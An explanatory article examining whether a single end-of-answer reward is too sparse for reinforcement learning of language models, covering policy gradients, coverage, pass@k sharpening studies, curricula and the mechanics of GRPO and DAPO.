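# Is a single reward at the end of an answer too sparse for reinforcement learning of language models?

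## The setting, and three meanings of "too sparse"

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how well it did), and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Developers now widely use it late in the training of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. In the simplest version, the model writes a complete solution, a checker compares the final answer with the correct one, and training uses only that result, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, credits this kind of training with dramatic gains in mathematics, coding and logical reasoning, and names DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 as examples. Many researchers nonetheless think that one number is too sparse a signal for a solution thousands of words long. "Too sparse" can mean several things, and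 evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

### Policies, rollouts and the outcome reward

A language model writes in tokens, each about the size of a word or part of a word. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model during training, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps or decisions in it.

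An outcome reward is a single reward for a whole response, given after the response ends. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists its usual sources as answer checkers, rule-based evaluators, and tests that run the code the model wrote. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the same setting step by step. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, each new token is an action, and the reward is zero at every step except the last, when the finished response is scored. The success probability, p, is the chance that one rollout on a given prompt earns the reward.

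An early token can come many thousands of tokens before that score. Zhang puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for grade-school word problems and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Agents, which act over many turns by calling tools or browsing the web, produce even longer records. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, and success or failure was known only at the end.

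### Feedback on single steps

Process supervision means training on feedback about individual steps. It covers two kinds of feedback that are easy to confuse.

One is the per-step reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define it so that each step h earns a reward r<sub>h</sub> and the outcome reward is the sum of these. If a task has four parts worth a quarter of a point each, a learner with per-step rewards receives each quarter point as it is earned, while a learner with an outcome reward receives only the total. The goal of training is the same in both cases, and only the timing and detail of the feedback differ.

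The other is the step-correctness label, a judgement by a person or a program on whether one reasoning step is valid. Lightman and colleagues collected such labels in 2023. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), people checked every step of a set of solutions, and a second model learned to predict their judgements. A learned model that scores the steps of a response is called a process reward model. Step-correctness labels need not add up to the outcome reward. A derivation with nine valid steps and an invalid tenth gets nine positive labels but an outcome reward of 0, while a solution with an error in the middle may still reach the right answer and get a reward of 1. Collecting step-correctness labels also takes more work. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reasons through a regulatory question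 in 12 steps, where process supervision requires 12 judgements and outcome supervision requires only the final ruling.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Most current methods turn the reward into a change in the model by some variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Write θ for the model's parameters and J(θ) for the average reward that the model earns. The direction in which to move the parameters is then

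$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, |y| its length in tokens, y<sub>t</sub> its t-th token and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> the tokens before that one. π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) is the probability the model gave to the token it drew. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>, is the change in the parameters that would make that token more likely in that place. R(x, y) is the outcome reward and b(x) is the baseline, explained below. 𝔼 is the average over prompts and over rollouts from the current model. In practice, the training program samples some rollouts, computes the bracket for each one, and averages the results. This doesn't require a derivative of the reward, so the reward can be a pass or fail from a test suite.

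The baseline is a reference value that the program subtracts from the reward to make the gradient estimate less noisy. Suppose a checker gives 11 for a right answer and 10 for a wrong one. Without a baseline, training pushes up every sampled response by about the same large amount, and the useful difference of 1 shows only after averaging over many samples. Subtracting 10.5 gives right answers +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. The average gradient stays the same because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so an equal push on every response cancels out on average. According to Han and Hu, this requires the baseline to be independent, given the prompt, of the response whose reward it corrects. It may depend on the prompt and even on other responses to it. A natural choice is the model's average reward on the prompt, which is p when the reward is 1 or 0. If p is 0.25, a success has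 weight +0.75 and a failure −0.25.

That weight estimates the advantage, which is how much better a choice is than the policy's average from the same point. It stands outside the sum over tokens in the formula, so all the tokens of a response share one value. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove this for a widely used descendant of REINFORCE and point out that the first token, the critical reasoning step and the filler therefore all receive the same credit.

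### The objection, premise by premise

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the objection its best-known form in October 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, which Roytburg (2025) described in *Fortune* as widely shared. Karpathy describes a model that makes a hundred or so attempts at a mathematics problem, three of which reach the answer in the back of the book. Training then makes every token of those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a minute of work produces a single number, which training applies to the whole attempt. A person, he says, would review their solution and work out which parts went well. He doesn't conclude that developers should drop the method, and says in the same answer that earlier training was much worse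 because it only imitated people.

Similar complaints appear in research papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single score at the end of a long response makes it hard to tell which of its tokens earned that score. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same difficulty for agents, and *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) assumes that outcome-only reward is too coarse for long-horizon training. Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier choices raised or lowered the final reward, and Zhang counts 56 core methods for it published between January 2024 and July 2026.

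Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. On a hard task a rollout almost never earns the outcome reward, so nearly every attempt ends in 0 and leaves nothing to reinforce.
2. When a rollout does succeed, the reward is one number for the whole response, and it leaves open which tokens helped.
3. A result of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the response.
4. Therefore a language model needs denser feedback than an outcome reward in order to learn.

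In the first three lines, "too sparse" means rare success, undivided credit and little information, respectively. One of these problems can occur without another. A model that has to guess one token out of a million rarely succeeds, but assigning credit is easy because it made only one choice. A model that solves half of its problems in 20,000 tokens each succeeds often, but each success credits all 20,000 tokens equally. A model that answers true-or-false questions with one token and gets half of them right has neither problem, but each question yields at most one bit, which matters if the model has a million facts to learn. Rare success and little information overlap, because a learner finds out very little from a result that is nearly always 0. Karpathy's example, with three successes in a hundred, is mainly about undivided credit, and his straw metaphor adds the complaint about little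 information.

Older work on reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that the literature often confuses delayed rewards with sparse ones. A reward is delayed when a long time separates an action from its result. A task is sparse when the result hardly varies with what the learner does, except in a few rare instances. An outcome reward on a long response is always delayed, but it is sparse only if the model's choices rarely change the result.

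Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the number of zero rewards is the wrong thing to measure. If a task of fixed length gives a reward only at the end, adding the same positive constant to the reward at every step makes the feedback dense, but it doesn't change the best policy or help the learner. They instead measure how much the action taken in a given state reveals about the total reward that follows, averaged over the states the policy visits. They call a task information-sparse when this quantity is close to zero for every policy with which learning might begin. "Denser" in the conclusion of the argument above therefore has to mean feedback that varies with what the model did, since more frequent feedback can be worthless. On this definition, sparsity also depends on both the task and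 the starting policy, so the same reward can be too sparse for one learner and adequate for another.

### A policy that starts at random

The objection is sound for a learner that knows nothing. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, with ten equally likely choices at each place, and the checker accepts only one sequence. The success probability is (1/10)<sup>20</sup>, or one success in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts on average. At a million attempts per second, the average wait for the first success is about three million years. Until then, every reward is 0 and so is the average reward, so every term in the estimated gradient is 0 and the parameters do not change. Giving all the tokens the same credit becomes a problem only after there is a success to credit. With feedback after every token, the learner would need at most ten guesses per place, or 200 in all.

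Experiments on toy problems show the same collapse at much smaller sizes. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used a row of n bits, which the learner must turn into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time. The reward is −1 at every step until the pattern matches. This reward is literally dense, but it is the same −1 nearly everywhere, much like the added constant in the argument of Arumugam and colleagues. DQN, a standard algorithm at the time, solved the task only up to 13 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that beyond 40 bits, standard methods are bound to fail because they will never receive any other reward. The usual remedy is a shaped reward, here a penalty that shrinks as the row gets closer to the target. It solves the toy problem, but designing one for a real task can take a lot of expert knowledge.

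*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) repeated the exercise with policy gradients, the family that includes the formula above. The method found excellent policies with 8 bits (256 possible patterns) but did no better than chance with 16 bits (65,536 patterns). Adding a baseline made no difference, because a baseline can only reduce noise in a signal that already exists.

Random exploration is much harder with text than with bits. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), an early attempt to train text generators with REINFORCE, considers a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, which gives between 10<sup>40</sup> and 10<sup>120</sup> possible sequences. The paper calls learning from a random initial policy extremely difficult. Karpathy describes a similar problem at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated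 web pages by keyboard and mouse. He says that when an agent hits keys at random, rewards are too sparse to learn from and the attempt uses a huge amount of computing. He blames the starting point more than the reward, because the agent was not built on a pretrained language model and so gave almost no probability to anything useful.

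## How a pretrained model makes success frequent enough to learn from

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model is pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Pretraining shifts probability from gibberish to responses that resemble what people write, which can greatly raise the chance of success. In the earlier example of a 20-token answer with ten equally likely choices at each place, one attempt in 10<sup>20</sup> succeeds. If pretraining raises the probability of the right token to 0.9 at each place, about 12% of attempts succeed, with no change to the checker, the answer's length or the single reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this head start as a key difference between language models and the systems that learned Go and Atari games from scratch.

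### The coverage coefficient

Coverage is how much probability the starting model already gives to good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, put a number on it. Their learner starts from a reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, and tries to earn a high average reward without moving too far from that model. Its objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference model, and a small β lets it change a lot. If π*<sub>β</sub> is the policy that maximises this objective, the coverage coefficient is

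$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response y to any prompt x. When the coefficient is large, the best policy often gives a response that the starting model almost never produces.

For an outcome reward of 0 or 1 on a single prompt, the coefficient has a simple form. All correct responses earn the same reward, so the best policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. (Favouring some of them over others would add to the KL penalty and earn nothing.) That leaves one number to choose, the new success probability q, where p is the old one. The objective becomes

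$$q-\beta\Big[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\Big].$$

Its derivative with respect to q is zero when q/(1−q) = e<sup>1/β</sup> · p/(1−p), so the best policy multiplies the odds of success by e<sup>1/β</sup>. Solving for q and dividing by p gives

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\frac{q}{p}=\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

As β falls towards zero, the coefficient approaches 1/p, which is also the average number of attempts per success. It is 5 for a prompt with p = 0.2 and a million for one with p = 10<sup>−6</sup>. With many prompts, the overall coefficient is the largest one for any single prompt. If β stays at 0.1, the coefficient cannot exceed e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, even when p is 10<sup>−6</sup>. But at that p, the best policy succeeds only about 2% of the time, because the penalty keeps it close to the starting model.

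Foster and colleagues relate the coefficient to two separate costs: the number of responses for which the learner requests a reward, and the number of responses that it samples from a model. Most current methods explore passively, which means that they sample from the model in training and learn from whatever comes up. For one such method, online DPO, Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound that Xie and colleagues proved in 2024. The method needs a number of rewards of at least the order of

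$$\min\big\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\ \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\big\},$$

where R<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward. In effect, the learner has to wait until a good response turns up by chance.

Active exploration, which deliberately tries responses unlike the earlier ones, can avoid the need for so many rewards. A method by Xie and colleagues needs a number of rewards that grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of features that describe a response and ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy. Coverage does not appear in that formula, but it still affects the number of samples. Foster and colleagues prove that when d is large enough, any algorithm in their framework must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling exponential in 1/β. Their proof uses a problem with a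 single good response among a great many others. A learner can search blindly through the possible parameter settings, which takes time exponential in d, or sample from the reference model until the good response appears.

Needing fewer rewards helps a lot when experts have to judge each response. When a program compares the final answer with the correct one, most of the computation usually goes into generating responses, and active exploration cannot avoid that. The theorem covers only linear softmax policies, which correspond roughly to a network in which only the last layer is trainable. The hard case in its proof also has only one prompt, so the theorem doesn't rule out that practice on easier prompts raises the success probability on harder ones.

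### Mixed groups, and the effect of length

Many current methods sample a group of G rollouts on the same prompt and compare their rewards. If every rollout in the group gets the same reward, these methods get no gradient from it. They learn only from mixed groups, which contain at least one success and one failure. All G rollouts succeed with probability p<sup>G</sup> and all fail with probability (1−p)<sup>G</sup>, so the chance of a mixed group is

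$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G,$$

as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, point out. The table shows how this chance falls with p.

| Success probability p | Average attempts per success | Mixed group, G = 8 | Mixed group, G = 16 | Mixed group, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.077 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.062 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1,000,000 | 0.000008 | 0.000016 | 0.000064 |

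When p is small, the chance of a mixed group is close to G times p, so there is no sharp threshold below which learning stops. If a developer samples 16 rollouts on each of 10,000 prompts with p = 0.001, one pass yields about 160 mixed groups, which is wasteful but usable. With p = 10<sup>−6</sup>, the developer would need about six passes, or a million rollouts, for a single mixed group. The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time yields a mixed group as rarely as one it solves 1% of the time.

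Longer tasks make success rarer because there are more chances to fail. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, all of which must be right, and each step succeeds or fails independently. At 90% reliability per step, the solution succeeds 0.9<sup>50</sup> of the time, or about 0.5%. At 98%, it succeeds about 36% of the time. Cutting the error rate by a factor of five thus makes success about 70 times as frequent and, with groups of 16, raises the share of mixed groups from about 8% to more than 99%. By the same arithmetic, the software agents described earlier, which took about 64 turns per task, would succeed 0.1% of the time at 90% reliability per turn and 27% of the time at 98%. An outcome reward can therefore stay frequent on long tasks if the reliability of each step rises with the number of steps. To keep p at 0.1, the error rate per step has to be about 2.3 divided by the number of steps.

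A mistake is less often fatal in a real solution than this calculation assumes, because a model can notice it and start again. Yue and colleagues show one such solution by Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model that had received no reinforcement learning. The problem comes from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model's first calculation gives a negative number of people, and its second gives the false equation 900 = 1,924. Each time, the model writes that there is an error and tries again, and its third attempt reaches the correct answer, 73. That attempt uses 1,924 for a total that should be 2,024 and 805 for one that should be 905, but the two errors cancel, so an outcome reward would give the response a 1.

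### Does training only sharpen what the model could already do?

If an outcome reward works because the starting model already succeeds now and then, training might only make those successes more frequent, which researchers call sharpening. Yue and colleagues tested for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. A problem that the model solves with probability p per sample has a 1−(1−p)<sup>k</sup> chance of counting as solved. At k = 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. At k = 256, it roughly measures what share of problems the model can solve at all, since even a problem with p = 0.01 has a 92% chance of counting as solved.

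"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compares models before and after training with outcome rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. The usual training method was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares the rewards of a group of answers to the same problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one of k sampled answers was correct. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

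In a controlled run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics, and held back 821 others for testing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
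| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first row, the starting model's average accuracy was only about 10%, yet it found a correct answer to two thirds of the problems within 256 attempts. Over the next 450 steps, accuracy on unseen problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by about five points. Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps.

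Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model could also solve 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. Lucky guesses could inflate these counts in mathematics, as the cancelling errors above illustrate, so Yue and colleagues checked the responses to the hardest problems by hand. Among 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one response with valid reasoning. They conclude that the base model's abilities limit those of the trained model.

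Newer work on small models mostly points the same way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picked out 29 grade-school problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before training and right afterwards, when it always chose its most probable token. Sampled 64 times on each, the untrained model solved all 29. Its average success rate on them was 23.5%, however, so these were near misses, and the test says little about problems that the base model almost never solves. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside trained models and concluded that training changes the distribution of final outputs and leaves the internal representations of arithmetic errors largely as they were. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training that this debate is about.)

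Outcome rewards can still be useful despite these findings. A model can learn from an outcome reward on a problem that it solves once in a hundred attempts, and a user who gets one answer per question benefits greatly if that rate rises from 1% to 50%. But the findings also suggest a limit, because if training raises the frequency of successes that the model already samples, the supply of those successes restricts what training can achieve.

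One objection is that these experiments ended too early. In *ProRL* (May 2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Plyusov and colleagues cite work on both sides and treat the question as open. There is modest support for the objection in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, where short training mostly improved the format of the answers, while sustained training also brought a smaller gain in reasoning itself. But extra steps alone are not enough, because pass@256 kept falling throughout the 450 steps in the table above.

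In a more detailed reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a fall in average pass@256 can hide new abilities, because the average combines the problems a model gains with those it loses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight rollouts per problem, and tracked results on each of 976 held-out problems. The base model had failed 265 of these in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

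Some of these changes are due to chance. If a problem's success probability is tiny and has not changed, a single success is as likely to fall in the second batch of 256 attempts as in the first, so one new success doesn't show that the model improved. Five successes would all fall in the second batch by chance only about 3% of the time. By that standard, only 3 of the 38 gains at the end are convincing on their own, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. The experiment gives some evidence that outcome rewards can make new problems solvable, and much stronger evidence that the model also stops solving some old ones under this recipe. It used one model and one training run per method.

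Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to updates on problems the model can already solve sometimes. If the model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its estimated p is 1/8 and its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can raise accuracy but can hardly raise pass@256. Most updates go to such problems, and each one concentrates the model's probability on fewer kinds of response. In their experiment, the last 15 epochs raised average accuracy on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

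*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains how the concentration happens. An outcome reward gives all correct responses the same score, so it does not favour a varied set of them over a narrow one. In practice, training favours the correct responses that are already common. If a method samples K rollouts, a correct solution with a probability far below 1/K will rarely appear among them. When it doesn't appear, it isn't reinforced, and it loses probability as other responses gain, because probabilities must sum to one. Over many updates it may become too rare to recover.

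Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often a group is mixed but misses such a solution. Suppose a model solves a prompt half the time and uses an unusual but valid method in 1% of all its attempts. With groups of eight, about 92% of groups are mixed and don't include the unusual method. With groups of two the figure is 49%, because half of the groups are uniform and cause no update, and with groups of 256 it is 8%, because most groups include the method. Medium-sized groups, which are the usual choice, are therefore the most likely to suppress it. Total accuracy on the prompt still rises, but the suppression matters if another problem can only be solved with the unusual method. Suppression doesn't fully explain why pass@k falls, because Plyusov and colleagues found that it could also fall in a maze task where every prompt had exactly one correct path.

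The narrowing seems to come more from how these methods use the reward than from the reward being a single number. Plyusov and colleagues kept the outcome reward but gave less weight to prompts that the model already solved often. With Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight, this raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% with ordinary GRPO to 70.3%. The evidence so far supports a weaker version of the claim by Yue and colleagues. Standard training with an outcome reward mostly makes existing successes more frequent, and its loss of rare successes is at least partly avoidable. It is still unclear whether such training can regularly reach solutions that the base model effectively never samples, and the experiments described here all used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer.

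### Prompts on which the model never succeeds

The complaint that success is too rare to learn from fully applies to a pretrained model only on prompts where none of its responses succeed. Several remedies make success more likely or make some use of the failures, while still scoring each response only once, at its end.

A developer can train first on problems that the model sometimes solves and move to harder ones later. In the simple model above, a learner that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a 10-step problem 35% of the time, which is ample for learning. If practice on short problems raises its reliability per step to 98%, its success rate on 50-step problems rises from 0.5% to 36% before it has trained on any of them. This assumes that the skill carries over from short problems to long ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026)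 claims that training in this order can give a model abilities that its base model lacked. The held-out results of Yue and colleagues show that skills carry over to new problems of similar difficulty, but they don't show transfer to harder ones.

**Starting from part of a solution.** If a correct 50-step solution is available, the developer can put the first 40 steps in the prompt and let the model write the last 10. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time then succeeds 35% of the time. Once training has raised the per-step rate on those 10 steps to 98%, the developer gives the model only the first 30 steps, and so on back to the beginning. If each stage has the same effect, the success rate never falls below about 15%, even when the model first attempts all 50 steps. Without the partial solutions, it would have started at 0.5%. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues proposed a version of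 this method in 2025, called "adaptively revealing rationales".

Foster and colleagues give a theoretical reason why partial responses can help. Under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy, a learner that explores token by token can replace the coverage coefficient for whole responses with one for single tokens. In the 20-token example, the ratio is 10<sup>20</sup> for the whole answer but only 10 at each token.

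A hint, such as an intermediate result or the name of a useful theorem, also raises the success probability, and it doesn't require a full solution. If a hint raises p from 0.001 to 0.1, the chance that a group of 16 responses is mixed rises from 1.6% to 81%. But the model then practises a different task, because the gradient makes good responses more likely when the hint is present. The developer has to remove the hints gradually or rely on the skill carrying over to prompts without them.

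Developers can also improve the starting model before reinforcement learning by training it on solutions written by a stronger model, which is called distillation. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version had clearly higher pass@k at every k they tested, an improvement that their models trained with outcome rewards did not achieve. They suggest that reinforcement learning could then start from the distilled model. Distillation requires a stronger model, so it cannot help the strongest model available.

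Chen and colleagues changed how training treats a group of responses with no successes. They gave each wrong response a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so training shifted probability from the sampled wrong answers to other responses. When they restricted updates to prompts with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested. Many of those prompts were still solvable, however. A prompt with a 5% chance of success per rollout shows no success in eight rollouts about 66% of the time.

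The full method puts about two thirds of its weight on prompts with no observed success and none on prompts the model solves in at least half of the rollouts. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. However, its single-attempt accuracy was lower than that of ordinary GRPO on all four benchmarks.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends more caution with such prompts. In a study of 3,000 prompts with three random seeds, ordinary training tended to harm performance on those that the base model solved only through repeated sampling. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on these prompts and sharpening only where correct answers are already common. The two approaches conflict on prompts with a few rare successes, and neither paper's experiments show which is better.

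*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for novelty to the outcome reward. The method averages the model's internal activations over the tokens of each response, and gives a larger bonus when this average differs from those of the other responses in the group. Even if every answer in a group is wrong, the scores still differ, so training can favour the more unusual attempts. With Qwen-2.5-7b-Instruct on AIME 2024, the model trained this way solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO version did in 256.

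The same measure of novelty can also select a few varied responses from a large pool before a checker scores any of them. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this improved the efficiency of checking by more than 50% on four of the five tasks Tuyls and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that it saves calls to the checker but not computation, because the model still has to generate the whole pool. This matches the trade-off in Foster and colleagues' theorem.

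## Group-relative advantages, step by step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), which had been the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning of language models. PPO trains a second network, called the value network or critic, to predict the final reward from any point in a response, and uses these predictions as a baseline. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need a value network.

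### From eight rollouts to one update

Suppose the model samples G = 8 rollouts on one prompt and a checker finds that two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO computes the advantage of rollout i as

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the two correct rollouts here balance the six wrong ones. The scale of the reward makes no difference. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, which would give this group the same advantages.

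The table shows how the advantages change with the number of correct rollouts. Successes and failures both get advantages of larger magnitude when they are rarer in the group.

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
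| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

GRPO then gives each rollout's advantage to all of its tokens. If one of the two correct solutions is 3,000 tokens long, all 3,000 get +1.73. The update raises the following objective, summed over the prompts in the batch:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big).$$

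Here ρ<sub>i,t</sub> is the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip function limits this ratio to a range around 1, usually 0.8 to 1.2. If the advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the token has become 20% more likely, so a single batch gives no incentive to raise its probability further. If the advantage is negative, the same happens once the token has become 20% less likely. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a KL penalty like the one in the previous section, but *DAPO* leaves it out because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

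On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect. The gradient is then the policy gradient from the first section, with the group-relative advantage in place of R − b and a division by length. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 responses per question and makes only one update per batch, so its clip never has an effect. *DAPO* makes 16 updates per batch, so its clip can take effect after the first. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio, a token sampled at probability 0.01 gets no further push above 0.012. A token sampled at 0.9 would have to reach an impossible 1.08, so the upper limit never holds it back. *DAPO* raises this limit to 1.28 to give unlikely tokens more room to grow.

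The division by |y<sub>i</sub>| gives every response the same total weight, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the influence of a token in a 1,000-token response. *DAPO* reports that long responses that are repetitive or garbled are then penalized too little. It replaces the division with a single average over all the tokens in the group. Every token in a response has the same advantage under both rules.

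### Groups in which every reward is the same

The first and last rows of the table show why only mixed groups produce a gradient. When all the rewards are the same, each one equals the mean, so every token gets an advantage of 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

These empty groups become more common as the model improves, because more of the training prompts get a correct answer in every rollout. A batch of 512 prompts may then contain far fewer that contribute to the gradient, which becomes noisier. *DAPO* addresses this with dynamic sampling, which draws extra prompts and discards those whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong until the batch is full of mixed groups. This requires more rollouts per update, but *DAPO* argues that it need not take much longer, since generation time usually depends on the slowest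 responses in a batch.

In *DAPO*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024. Changes to the clip, the length weighting and the treatment of overlong responses raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. Dynamic sampling gave the largest single gain, but *DAPO* added the changes one after another, so the result doesn't show how much it would contribute alone. The reward was still a single number per response, so the 20-point rise suggests that at least some disappointing results with outcome rewards come from how the algorithm uses those rewards.

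*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling discards the prompts most useful for training. When every prompt gets the same number of rollouts, hard prompts usually produce only failures and are dropped, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. This happens in *DAPO*, but it would happen without the filter too, because a group of eight failures also contributes nothing to the gradient in plain GRPO. Dynamic sampling replaces that group with another from the same pool of prompts, which on average leaves the relative influence of hard and medium prompts unchanged.

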